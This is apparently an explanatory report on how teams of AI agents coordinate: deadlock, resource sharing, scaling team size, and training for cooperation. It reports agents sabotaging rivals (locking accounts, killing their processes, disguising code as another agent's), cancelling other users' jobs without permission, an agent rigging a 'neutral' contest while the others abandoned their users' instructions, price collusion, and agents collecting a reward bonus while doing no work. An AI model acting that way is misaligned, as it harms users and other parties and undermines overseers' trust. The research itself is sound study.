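The chance of deadlock is 25% for three agents that choose at random (p = 0.5) and 86% for three that favour the right fork 95% of the time. With five agents, these figures fall to 6% and 77%, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that chooses differently, and one such agent can break the deadlock.

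Messages didn't help because they arrived one step late, after the sender had already acted. Agents also did what they had announced only 29–44% of the time. Taking turns worked for GPT-5.2 because each agent could see which forks were taken, but with five agents it produced only about a quarter as many meals per step as choosing at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of runs even when its agents took turns, mostly because they kept waiting.

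A later version of the paper identifies simple remedies for deadlock. Five agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. An extra paragraph of instructions that either told agents to randomise their timing or gave odd and even seats different orders for picking up forks cut Gemini's rate to zero in 20 runs. Several rounds of discussion before each move also nearly eliminated deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that deadlock stems more from the rules of interaction than from the model's ability. But the agents hadn't come up with the better rules on their own, so someone had to supply them.

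Agents can avoid deadlock without getting any work done. In a follow-up study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five agents running on Mistral-Small earned an average reward of 0.827 without eating any meals. The scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock, which agents could collect by doing nothing useful.

### Too many requests and too few

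Agents that think alike can also overload a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117, about one in 20,000. The queue became nearly useless because each agent had a reason to send requests more often when the others did.

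*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which agents leave capacity unused. In one test, groups of nine agents could finish all eight jobs only if at least six agents asked for resource A and at least two asked for resource B. Putting a different random number in each agent's prompt hardly changed the total number of requests for A (158 instead of 160 out of 216), but the choices within each group became more varied, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. The random numbers helped because they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently.

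### Three agents, one program, three languages

Anthropic also gave agents goals they could not all achieve. Three agents running the same model each had to convert one Python program into a different programming language. They worked on the same machine for up to four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model.

Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their rivals' work. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' software, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

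Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The agents reached a truce once they realised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent using Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions.

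The 98% figure covers only how the conflicts ended, and agents running Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate is separate from other abilities, and that more capable models can use force more quickly. Still, runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce far more often than runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. All three agents in a run were copies of one model, which may make it easier for them to understand each other, so agents from different companies might find a truce harder to reach.

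### When agreement hurts everyone else

Skill at reaching agreement isn't always good for other people. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which each bought at a wholesale price of 10. In this kind of market, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so rivals should undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

Suppose three sellers all charge 15 and share 90 customers equally. Each makes a profit of 5 per customer, so each earns 30 × 5 = 150. If one cuts its price to 14, it gets all the customers and earns 90 × 4 = 360 until the others follow. Each seller therefore gains from a price cut in the short run, but all of them earn more if none cuts.

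When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The agents in the vending competition also discussed fixing prices.

Agents don't always sustain such cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by betraying the other, but both do better over time if neither betrays the other. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other in this game, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

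### One agent per user

Conflicts will often be milder than a fight over one program, as when colleagues want different things from the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 such scenarios in four settings. It compared one agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens. One scenario has 92 jobs needing 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million, so the agents have to decide which jobs matter most. They can judge this from the deadlines and consequences users describe. In another setting, agents book urgent patients into a full clinic and find new appointments for the patients they displace. The table shows results as a share of the best possible outcome.

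| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the remaining setting, a group placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one user had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

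The single agent has an advantage because it sees every request, but missing information explains only part of the gap. In clinic cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, one agent had all the facts for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed. Many agents offered a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. In the budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

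In the budget setting, agents could also get good results without cooperating well. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, since the budget couldn't cover every job and someone had to cut the less important ones. But few users would want a stranger's agent to cancel their work. A Claude model judged whether each agent had permission, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones, so the comparison between companies' models is less certain than the scores.

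Different settings needed different remedies.

- **Token budget:** An extra lead agent, told to put the most valuable jobs first, raised teams of four and eight above the single agent.
- **Clinic:** Firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. The researchers wrote these instructions for the teams, so the single agent's 84% is no longer a fair comparison.
- **Group orders:** Agents often paid before they had read a message containing the special request. When the software blocked payment until they had read everything, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

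These remedies were possible without a better model, but they require someone with authority over the shared system. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be no such person.

### Contests and a colony in Minecraft

Researchers at Olam Labs and the startup investor Y Combinator set up small contests between teams of agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, GPT-6.1 Sol agents beat Claude Opus 5.5 agents 6–1 at Mindustry, a game about building defences and attacking. The researchers thought the GPT agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a leader but made decisions democratically. Evenly matched teams would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in eight, so the score is only weak evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol or its style of organisation is better.

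In a ten-against-ten Minecraft contest, a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed it and told each other how to get around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In a contest, sharing a solution within the team can matter as much as predicting what the opponent will do.

The same GPT model did badly without an opponent when the researchers told 50 agents to build a thriving civilisation in three hours. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that 46 of the other 49 agents first wrote to Ada, apparently because she was at the top of the directory, and she became the leader without an election. After monsters killed 22 agents in the first 20 minutes, Ada ordered everyone to wait in shelters for assignments. Agents that died lost little more than their equipment, but the group never became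 as ambitious again as it had been at the start, and four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who could fertilise one wheat plant.

A smaller team with a definite goal did much better. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four Gemini 4 Argon agents that tried to kill the dragon at the end of the game. They divided the work, warned each other of dangers and succeeded after about 27 hours and 605 deaths. They exchanged only 229 messages, while the colony had sent about 5,900 in three hours. The two experiments differed in model, team size, goal and time limit, and each report covers a single run, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the better result.

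## More agents on one problem, from teams of ten to ten thousand

A developer with a large budget can put a hundred or even ten thousand agents on one problem. The agents can work separately, join one big team, or form many small teams that never communicate with each other. Wang and colleagues call the last arrangement parallel agent teams. They compared it with the other two on tasks where a verifier could pick out the best result.

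### A hundred agents, arranged in three ways

The study covered 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs that run on AI chips, completing a formal mathematical proof, and using well measurements to find the source of groundwater pollution. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B. The agents had 12 hours per task (six for one cybersecurity task), and on most tasks they could submit attempts to an automatic scorer throughout. Only the best attempt counted. Teammates shared a forum but had no leader or assigned roles.

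The researchers ran about 100 separate agents and ten teams of ten on each task. With 100 agents on each side, the teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. The table shows six tasks, including one that the teams lost. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | Average agent | Average team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson Formalization: fill gaps in a proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
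| Graph Node Classification: sort the points of a network into categories | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Borden Source Inversion: find the source of pollution | 49.1 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| KDA Chunk Forward: speed up a chip program | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Ad Placement Optimization: arrange rectangles on a grid | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode: write a chip program under strict rules | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

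Across all 12 tasks, the best team scored 27% higher on average than the best separate agent. More than half of that average comes from the Carleson proof, where the best team scored nearly three times as high. Without it, the average lead is about 12%. Each task also had only about ten teams, so "best of ten teams" is close to the single best result observed, and one lucky run could change it. The comparison with 50 agents on each side depends less on luck because it averages over many possible choices of five teams. In that comparison, the teams won on 11 of the 12 tasks.

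Teams helped most when lone agents rarely succeeded but could make partial progress. In the Carleson task, an agent that fills one gap in the proof can post its work for the others to use. On Kimi-Linear Decode, almost every attempt scored zero, so the agents had little to share. On Ad Placement Optimization, ten separate agents already came within a few percent of the best score any method reached.

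The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. It did 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on all four, and on two of them it also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 members. But the researchers ran these sizes only once or twice per task, partly because of the expense. On the KDA task, one team of 100 used 140 high-end AI chips for 12 hours.

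### The expected best of N attempts

A short formula explains most of these results. The score of one attempt, whether by an agent or by a team, varies from run to run. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. The score of attempt i is then

Xᵢ = μ + σZᵢ,

where Zᵢ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attempt with the highest Z also has the highest X, so the best of N attempts scores μ + σ × max(Z₁, …, Z_N). Averaging over luck gives

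expected best = μ + σ × a_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

To calculate a_N, let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw is below z. The largest of N independent draws is below z only if all of them are, which happens with probability Φ(z)^N. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest draw, Nφ(z)Φ(z)^(N−1), where φ is the bell curve itself. The expected maximum is therefore

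a_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

with the integral running over all values of z. It has no simple solution for most values of N, but a computer can evaluate it.

| Attempts (N) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_N | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

The first few attempts add the most. Going from one attempt to 10 raises the expected best by about 1.5 standard deviations, going from 10 to 100 adds about one more, and going from 100 to 200 adds only a quarter of one. For large N, a_N grows roughly like √(2 ln N), although this approximation is too high at N = 100, where it gives 3.03.

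On Graph Node Classification, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. A budget of 100 agents buys 100 separate attempts or ten team attempts, so the formula predicts:

- **100 separate agents:** 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82
- **Ten teams of ten:** 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Luck added about 30 points for the separate agents and 13 for the teams, but the teams started 27 points higher.

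One team of 100 is a single attempt, so it gains nothing from the variation between runs: a₁ is 0, and its expected score is its mean. It does better on average only if that mean is higher than the expected best score of ten smaller teams. On this task, two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100, so a larger team can sometimes be worth it.

The formula also shows how much better than a single agent a team of ten must be to justify using ten agents. If agents and teams have the same standard deviation, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents when the team's mean is higher by more than a₁₀₀ − a₁₀, or 0.97 standard deviations. The required lead is 1.30 standard deviations with only 20 agents and 0.73 with 1,000. Small teams therefore become a better choice as the number of agents grows, because extra separate attempts raise the expected best result by less when there are already many.

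The predictions are much worse when scores don't follow a bell curve. On Ad Placement Optimization, a few failed runs increased the standard deviation to 17.9, so the formula predicted that the best of 100 agents would score 107 on a scale that ends at 100. The actual score was 77.3. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win.

A stronger model changes both μ and σ. GPT-5.6-sol usually scored high and varied little between runs, so extra runs didn't help much. Teams of the much weaker Qwen model beat five GPT-5.6-sol agents on four of eight tasks for the same price. Teams helped less often with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model stronger than Qwen. DeepSeek teams beat separate DeepSeek agents at every budget on three of eight tasks and tied on three. The separate agents stayed about a point ahead on the Carleson proof and led on the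 cybersecurity task until both reached the maximum score. As in the study of 260 configurations by Kim and colleagues, teams helped less where one agent already did well.

### Why large teams and managers did worse

Wang and colleagues think that large teams do worse because their members settle on the same solution too early. Agents in their forums agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one team of nine working on the pollution task, when one agent submitted a new best answer, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes. Eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying helps members of a small team catch up with the best one, but in a team of 100 it can leave nearly everyone improving the same idea while other ideas go untested.

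Copies of one model tend to make similar choices even before they copy each other. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects: a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could have shared what they learned on their forum. Adding more copies of one model therefore adds less variety than you would expect from the number of agents.

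The forum may also have held back the largest teams. Teams of 64 or 100 agents wrote thousands of posts, but the forum's index showed each agent only the newest 100 titles and any others it hadn't read. Agents in smaller teams could see every title. A better way to search old posts might help the larger teams.

Putting one agent in charge made teams of ten perform worse. The manager assigned work to the nine others, which reported only to it. These teams scored below both leaderless teams and separate agents on all three tasks tested. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average leaderless team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

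Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with CooperBench, where a lead agent improved the work of two programming agents. Those two had to fit their features together, so someone had to check the combined code. In the tasks here, all the agents were trying to improve a single score and could adopt a teammate's better solution without permission. This optimisation experiment also used only one small model, which may have been a poor manager.

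Agents rarely took charge on their own. The researchers found only five runs, out of 707 with forums, in which one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. In one of these, a team of five was looking for the pollution source, and each agent could test one answer every two minutes. After a teammate found a promising area, another agent divided up the search, settled a disagreement with a single test, and queued the next tests with an agent assigned to each. The others followed its plan. But the lead agent also made one teammate wait about 50 minutes, and the team finished fourth of ten teams of that size.

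### Games that separate agents almost never finish

A team of five agents that beats the best of five separate agents may still do no better than the best of ten or twenty. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) measured how many separate agents it takes to match a team. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games with no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules, the goal and what each control does, then clear six to ten levels with a limited number of actions.

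The method tries to stop agents from settling on one idea too soon. Each agent first claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that differs from those already claimed. It then posts its results to a shared log with enough evidence for others to repeat them. It should adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and should still keep one variation of its own.

Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 games, with 64 single-agent runs per game and 20 runs for each team size. A game counted as solved if any agent cleared every level.

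| Number of agents | Best of the separate agents | Team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

So a team of five did as well as 33 separate agents, but this comparison depends on very few successes. The published rates imply that single agents finished a game in only eight of 1,600 runs. Six of those were on a game called FT09, and the other two were on two different games. One more success or failure could noticeably change the figure of 33. The teams' successes also came from only four of the 25 games.

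The results for individual games are clearer. Teams of three solved FT09 in 90% of runs, compared with about 26% for the best of three separate agents. In another game, LP85, no single agent succeeded in 64 runs, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Bad luck alone can't explain that gap. An agent with a true success rate of 4.6% would have about a 5% chance of failing all 64 runs. Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time (1 − 0.954^5).

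A single agent didn't match a team even when given as many actions. Park and colleagues gave one agent five times its normal allowance, the same total as a team of five, on LP85 and one other game. Its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%, and it never finished the other game, which teams solved in 15% of runs. But when a team of five had to split one agent's normal allowance, it did worse than that agent alone, because each agent needs enough actions to discover something before it has anything useful to share.

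By the end, teams had also used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. The extra tokens don't explain the whole advantage, because separate agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five, to reach the same success rates. At low budgets, up to about 400,000 tokens per agent, the separate agents succeeded more often.

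Working as a team, Sonnet 4.6 agents finished a game that the model could not finish alone. But Sonnet 4.6 was not a leading model by then, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily.

The researchers followed up with two longer tasks. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces made of small squares into the smallest possible box. The researchers ran 60 separate Sonnet 4.6 agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so both groups had the same number of agent-hours. The best team scored 0.945, where 1 is a perfect fit. The best separate agent scored 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894.

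The best team's record shows how one agent's unsuccessful work became useful to another.

1. The first agent noticed that its program left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. It proposed placing each piece where it touches the most squares already occupied, but its own version was too slow, and the score hardly moved for half an hour.
2. The second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message without reading its code. It made the search fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90.
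3. The third agent made the program count the walls of the box as occupied squares too, so that pieces would also fit snugly into corners. Further changes brought the score to 0.945.

The strongest separate agent had also tried maximising contact but didn't get the same results. This comparison is between the best runs, so it is weak evidence of how a typical team performs.

In the other task, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to make the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. The team had trailed the separate agents for about the first hour. One team member later combined its own design, which had fallen behind the team's best, with a teammate's smaller scoring component, and this led to the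 final program.

In both tasks, agents could use a reliable score to tell whose idea was better. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs where agents may not be able to tell which partial solution is best, a team of two did no better than two separate agents. This is weaker evidence because the team was so small, but it fits the researchers' explanation that agents need to verify progress before they can build on it.

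### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest known effort of this kind solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force pushes it. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

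OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the agents worked. They ran on an unreleased model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other but not other groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

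The agents produced the proof, but people made several decisions about where they should look.

1. **Choosing the problems.** OpenAI began on September 1 with all the open Millennium Problems and a few easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.
2. **Moving agents.** One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). When agents solved it, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the bigger problems. It moved agents over from the others and gave them the Euler solution.
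3. **Upgrading the model.** OpenAI was still training the model, and switched the agents to a newer version during the effort.
4. **Passing ideas between groups.** Staff encouraged groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.

This arrangement resembles Wang and colleagues' parallel teams, except that those teams never learned from each other. OpenAI let its groups develop separate ideas and then shared the best ones. In principle, this approach can keep the variety of small teams and still let a discovery spread. But OpenAI didn't test it against other arrangements or explain how 10,000 agents divided the work.

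While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of this, each sent on average about 270 messages, or three an hour, and produced about 13 million tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents evidently worked alone for long stretches between messages.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

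The Euler result took far fewer agents. Nearly 100 worked for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours in total. The Navier–Stokes group used up to 880,000 agent-hours, up to about 176 times as many. A hundred agents can therefore be enough to solve a well-known research problem when the model is strong enough. But this doesn't show that 100 would have been enough for Navier–Stokes, which was a harder problem, and the agents working on it already had the Euler solution to build on.

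Information from outside may have helped too. OpenAI launched the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, which suggested that such problems were within reach. OpenAI later connected the rumour to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem in a very different way, but their Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one the two men were using. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it became public.

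Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, credits the strength of the new model far more than teamwork. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and said 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't run that experiment because it would cost too much.

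Brown's view is somewhat credible because he has spent years on teamwork between agents and has little reason to play down its contribution. But his 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the proof needed both a strong model and many agents, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. OpenAI now trains some of its models to work with other agents, so part of the new model's strength may be skill at teamwork. A comparison with smaller groups, all running the same model and starting from the same Euler solution, would be more informative than a percentage.

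### Speed and new ability

Extra agents may only bring forward a result that one agent would have reached eventually. Economists have a simple formula for how much time extra workers save. If n workers share a job, they finish it

n^λ times as fast as one worker,

where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a hundred workers are a hundred times as fast. A lower value means that they get in each other's way, so economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for teams of people. The table shows what that range would mean if it held for any number of agents.

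| Agents | Times faster than one agent | Total agent-hours, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3–5 | 2–3 times |
| 100 | 10–25 | 4–10 times |
| 1,000 | 32–126 | 8–32 times |
| 10,000 | 100–631 | 16–100 times |

By this formula, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days for the Navier–Stokes proof instead of 88 hours. That fits Brown's guess that a smaller group could have succeeded, but Ord's estimate comes from a different model, and nobody has shown that the same exponent holds for swarms this large.

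Results for small teams fall in the same range. For its system card on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tested a team of five on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online. On the hardest questions, the team was typically about three times as fast as one agent, which implies an exponent of 0.68. On questions that earlier models always answered correctly, the team was no faster, probably because coordination took as much time as the agents saved by working in parallel.

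Across all the questions, the team of five scored 85.4% in a fifth of the time that a single agent took to score 84.3%. The token limits probably explain part of that speed, because each member of the team had to stop after 1 million tokens, while the single agent could continue to 10 million. Anthropic calculated these times from the agents' token counts and tool use rather than timing the runs, so that busy servers wouldn't affect the comparison.

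ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation, gave a similar result. A team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, an exponent of 0.54. But by the end of the run, the team and the single agent had nearly the same score.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, showed the same pattern with larger teams. According to Understanding AI, the model's system card shows that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

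Extra time doesn't always have this effect. On Graph Node Classification, Wang and colleagues found that an agent working alone averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so the second six hours added little. Two agents sharing a forum for six hours, which is the same number of agent-hours as the twelve-hour run, averaged 57.4. But the better of two agents working separately averaged 57.6, so the gain came from making a second attempt, not from sharing ideas.

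Larger teams improved by more than extra attempts alone would explain. On the KDA task, separate agents' scores clustered just below 12, and the best of 100 reached 11.8. The average team of ten scored 13.1, and eight of the ten teams beat all 100 separate agents. Together with Park and colleagues' results on LP85, this is good evidence that teams can reach results that the same model rarely or never reaches alone in the time available.

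These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. A single agent on ProgramBench kept making progress, so it eventually caught up with the team. On LP85 and the KDA task, separate agents got stuck and more time or attempts added little, but a teammate's discovery could help them make progress again. A team therefore adds speed if an agent working alone would keep improving, and new ability if it would get stuck. A stronger model might not get stuck in the same place.

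Some tasks have no single solution. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, the swarm of 45 agents outperformed separate agents mostly because it used more tokens and searched more widely. But it was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate when its run ended, with no sign of diminishing returns. When there are many unrelated flaws, one agent can find some and still leave plenty for the others.

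The agents in that search also specialised in particular kinds of flaw, built their own tools and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. The number of flaws found depended heavily on the model. A swarm running Mythos Preview found 266, while one running Opus 4.8 found 41.

Speed can also lead to greater ability indirectly. If a swarm helps researchers run experiments on improving AI, the next model may be better, even though the swarm's own agents stay the same. According to Understanding AI, Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he didn't rule out a threefold speed-up. Adding agents can't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run, so extra agents help most when researchers can run many experiments at once.

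## Agents trained to cooperate

Most of the teams described so far used existing models without further training. Developers can also train a model as part of a team, which lets them compare the same model before and after training.

### Why a good reasoner can be a poor teammate

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model a problem, lets it work alone and rewards a correct answer. The model gets practice at long, uninterrupted reasoning, but not at telling others what it has found or reading messages while it reasons. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

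Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, observed something similar in a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each of four agents held a number that the others needed and was told to share it. Early in training, agents typically reasoned for 700 to 880 words before acting. When news of a teammate's message interrupted this first stretch of reasoning, 37–42% of agents never sent a message, compared with 11–13% of agents that weren't interrupted. The interrupted agents that sent nothing turned to their inbox and didn't get back to sharing their number. Agents that reason for longer are also more likely to be interrupted, so the interruption may not be the only cause.

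### Who gets the credit

Suppose four agents each hold one fact, and the team needs all four. Three send theirs, the fourth stays silent, and the team fails. If all four get the same reward of zero, training discourages the three helpful agents as much as the silent one. When a team succeeds, training encourages a member that sent twenty pointless messages as much as it encourages the others. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

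If a developer rewards each agent only for its own result, an agent may have no reason to help the others. The developer can instead estimate what the team would have achieved if one agent had acted differently, and reward that agent for the difference. Such estimates are hard to make for a single message. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works on training teams and related subjects. The smallest unit that received credit or a similar signal was the individual agent in 23 of them and the message in only two. Only one of those two explicitly estimated what would have happened without a given message.

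As of May 2026, Zhang had also found no method that explicitly trained agents to decide when to stop. This gap matters because stopping too soon was the most common failure when Liu and colleagues divided data among agents. But Zhang selected the works by hand, so the counts don't describe the whole field.

### How s³ trains a team

Jha and colleagues' method, s³, compares whole teams that attempt the same problem and gives every member of a team the same reward, without working out who earned it. All the agents are copies of one model, with no leader, roles or fixed turns.

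1. The harness gives one problem to eight separate teams of four. Each agent has its own copy of the task and may write about 8,000 tokens. It also gets a random name, which prevents the agents from learning a rule such as "agent_1 always collects the answers".
2. The agents work at the same time and can message one teammate or all of them whenever they choose. The harness tells the recipient that a message has arrived, but the recipient has to use a tool to read it. Agents generate text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens, so notifications can reach them between pieces and a slow agent doesn't hold up the rest.
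3. Each team receives a single reward:

   R = S × (1 − 0.25 × u).

   S is 1 if at least one member gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of the team's total token allowance that it used.
4. The training program works out how far each team's reward lies from the average of the eight:

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R).
5. The update makes everything written by members of an above-average team more likely, whether reasoning, messages or actions, and does the opposite for a below-average team. The program then repeats the process on new problems, for 200 updates in total.

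A team that succeeds after using 40% of its tokens gets a reward of 0.9, one that succeeds after using all of them gets 0.75, and one that fails gets 0. If two of the eight teams score 0.9 and the other six fail, the average reward is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. The two successful teams then have an A of about +1.7, and the other six have an A of about −0.6.

The token penalty discourages needless messages. It applies only to teams that succeed, because otherwise a team that was likely to fail could improve its reward by giving up early. The reward depends on the team's best answer, not the average of its members' answers. Jha and colleagues argue that rewarding the average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then debate until they agree.

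In a single attempt, this method still rewards a useless member of a successful team. But over thousands of attempts, useful habits turn up more often in successful teams, while the effects of habits that are equally common in both kinds of team cancel out. The agents learn nothing from a problem on which all eight teams get the same reward. Early in training, teams in the number task succeeded only about 3% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance of success, all eight teams would fail on about 78% of problems (0.97^8).

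### Combining private numbers

In the first of two tasks, each agent receives a number from 1 to 99, written in words. The team succeeds if any member submits all the team's numbers in ascending order. Jha and colleagues trained the same model in three ways and tested four-agent teams on 32 new problems, six times each.

| What the training reinforced | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
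| Success by any member of the team (s³) | 1.6% | 93% |
| Every action of successful teams, by imitation | 1.6% | 35% |
| Each agent's own success | 1.6% | 13% |

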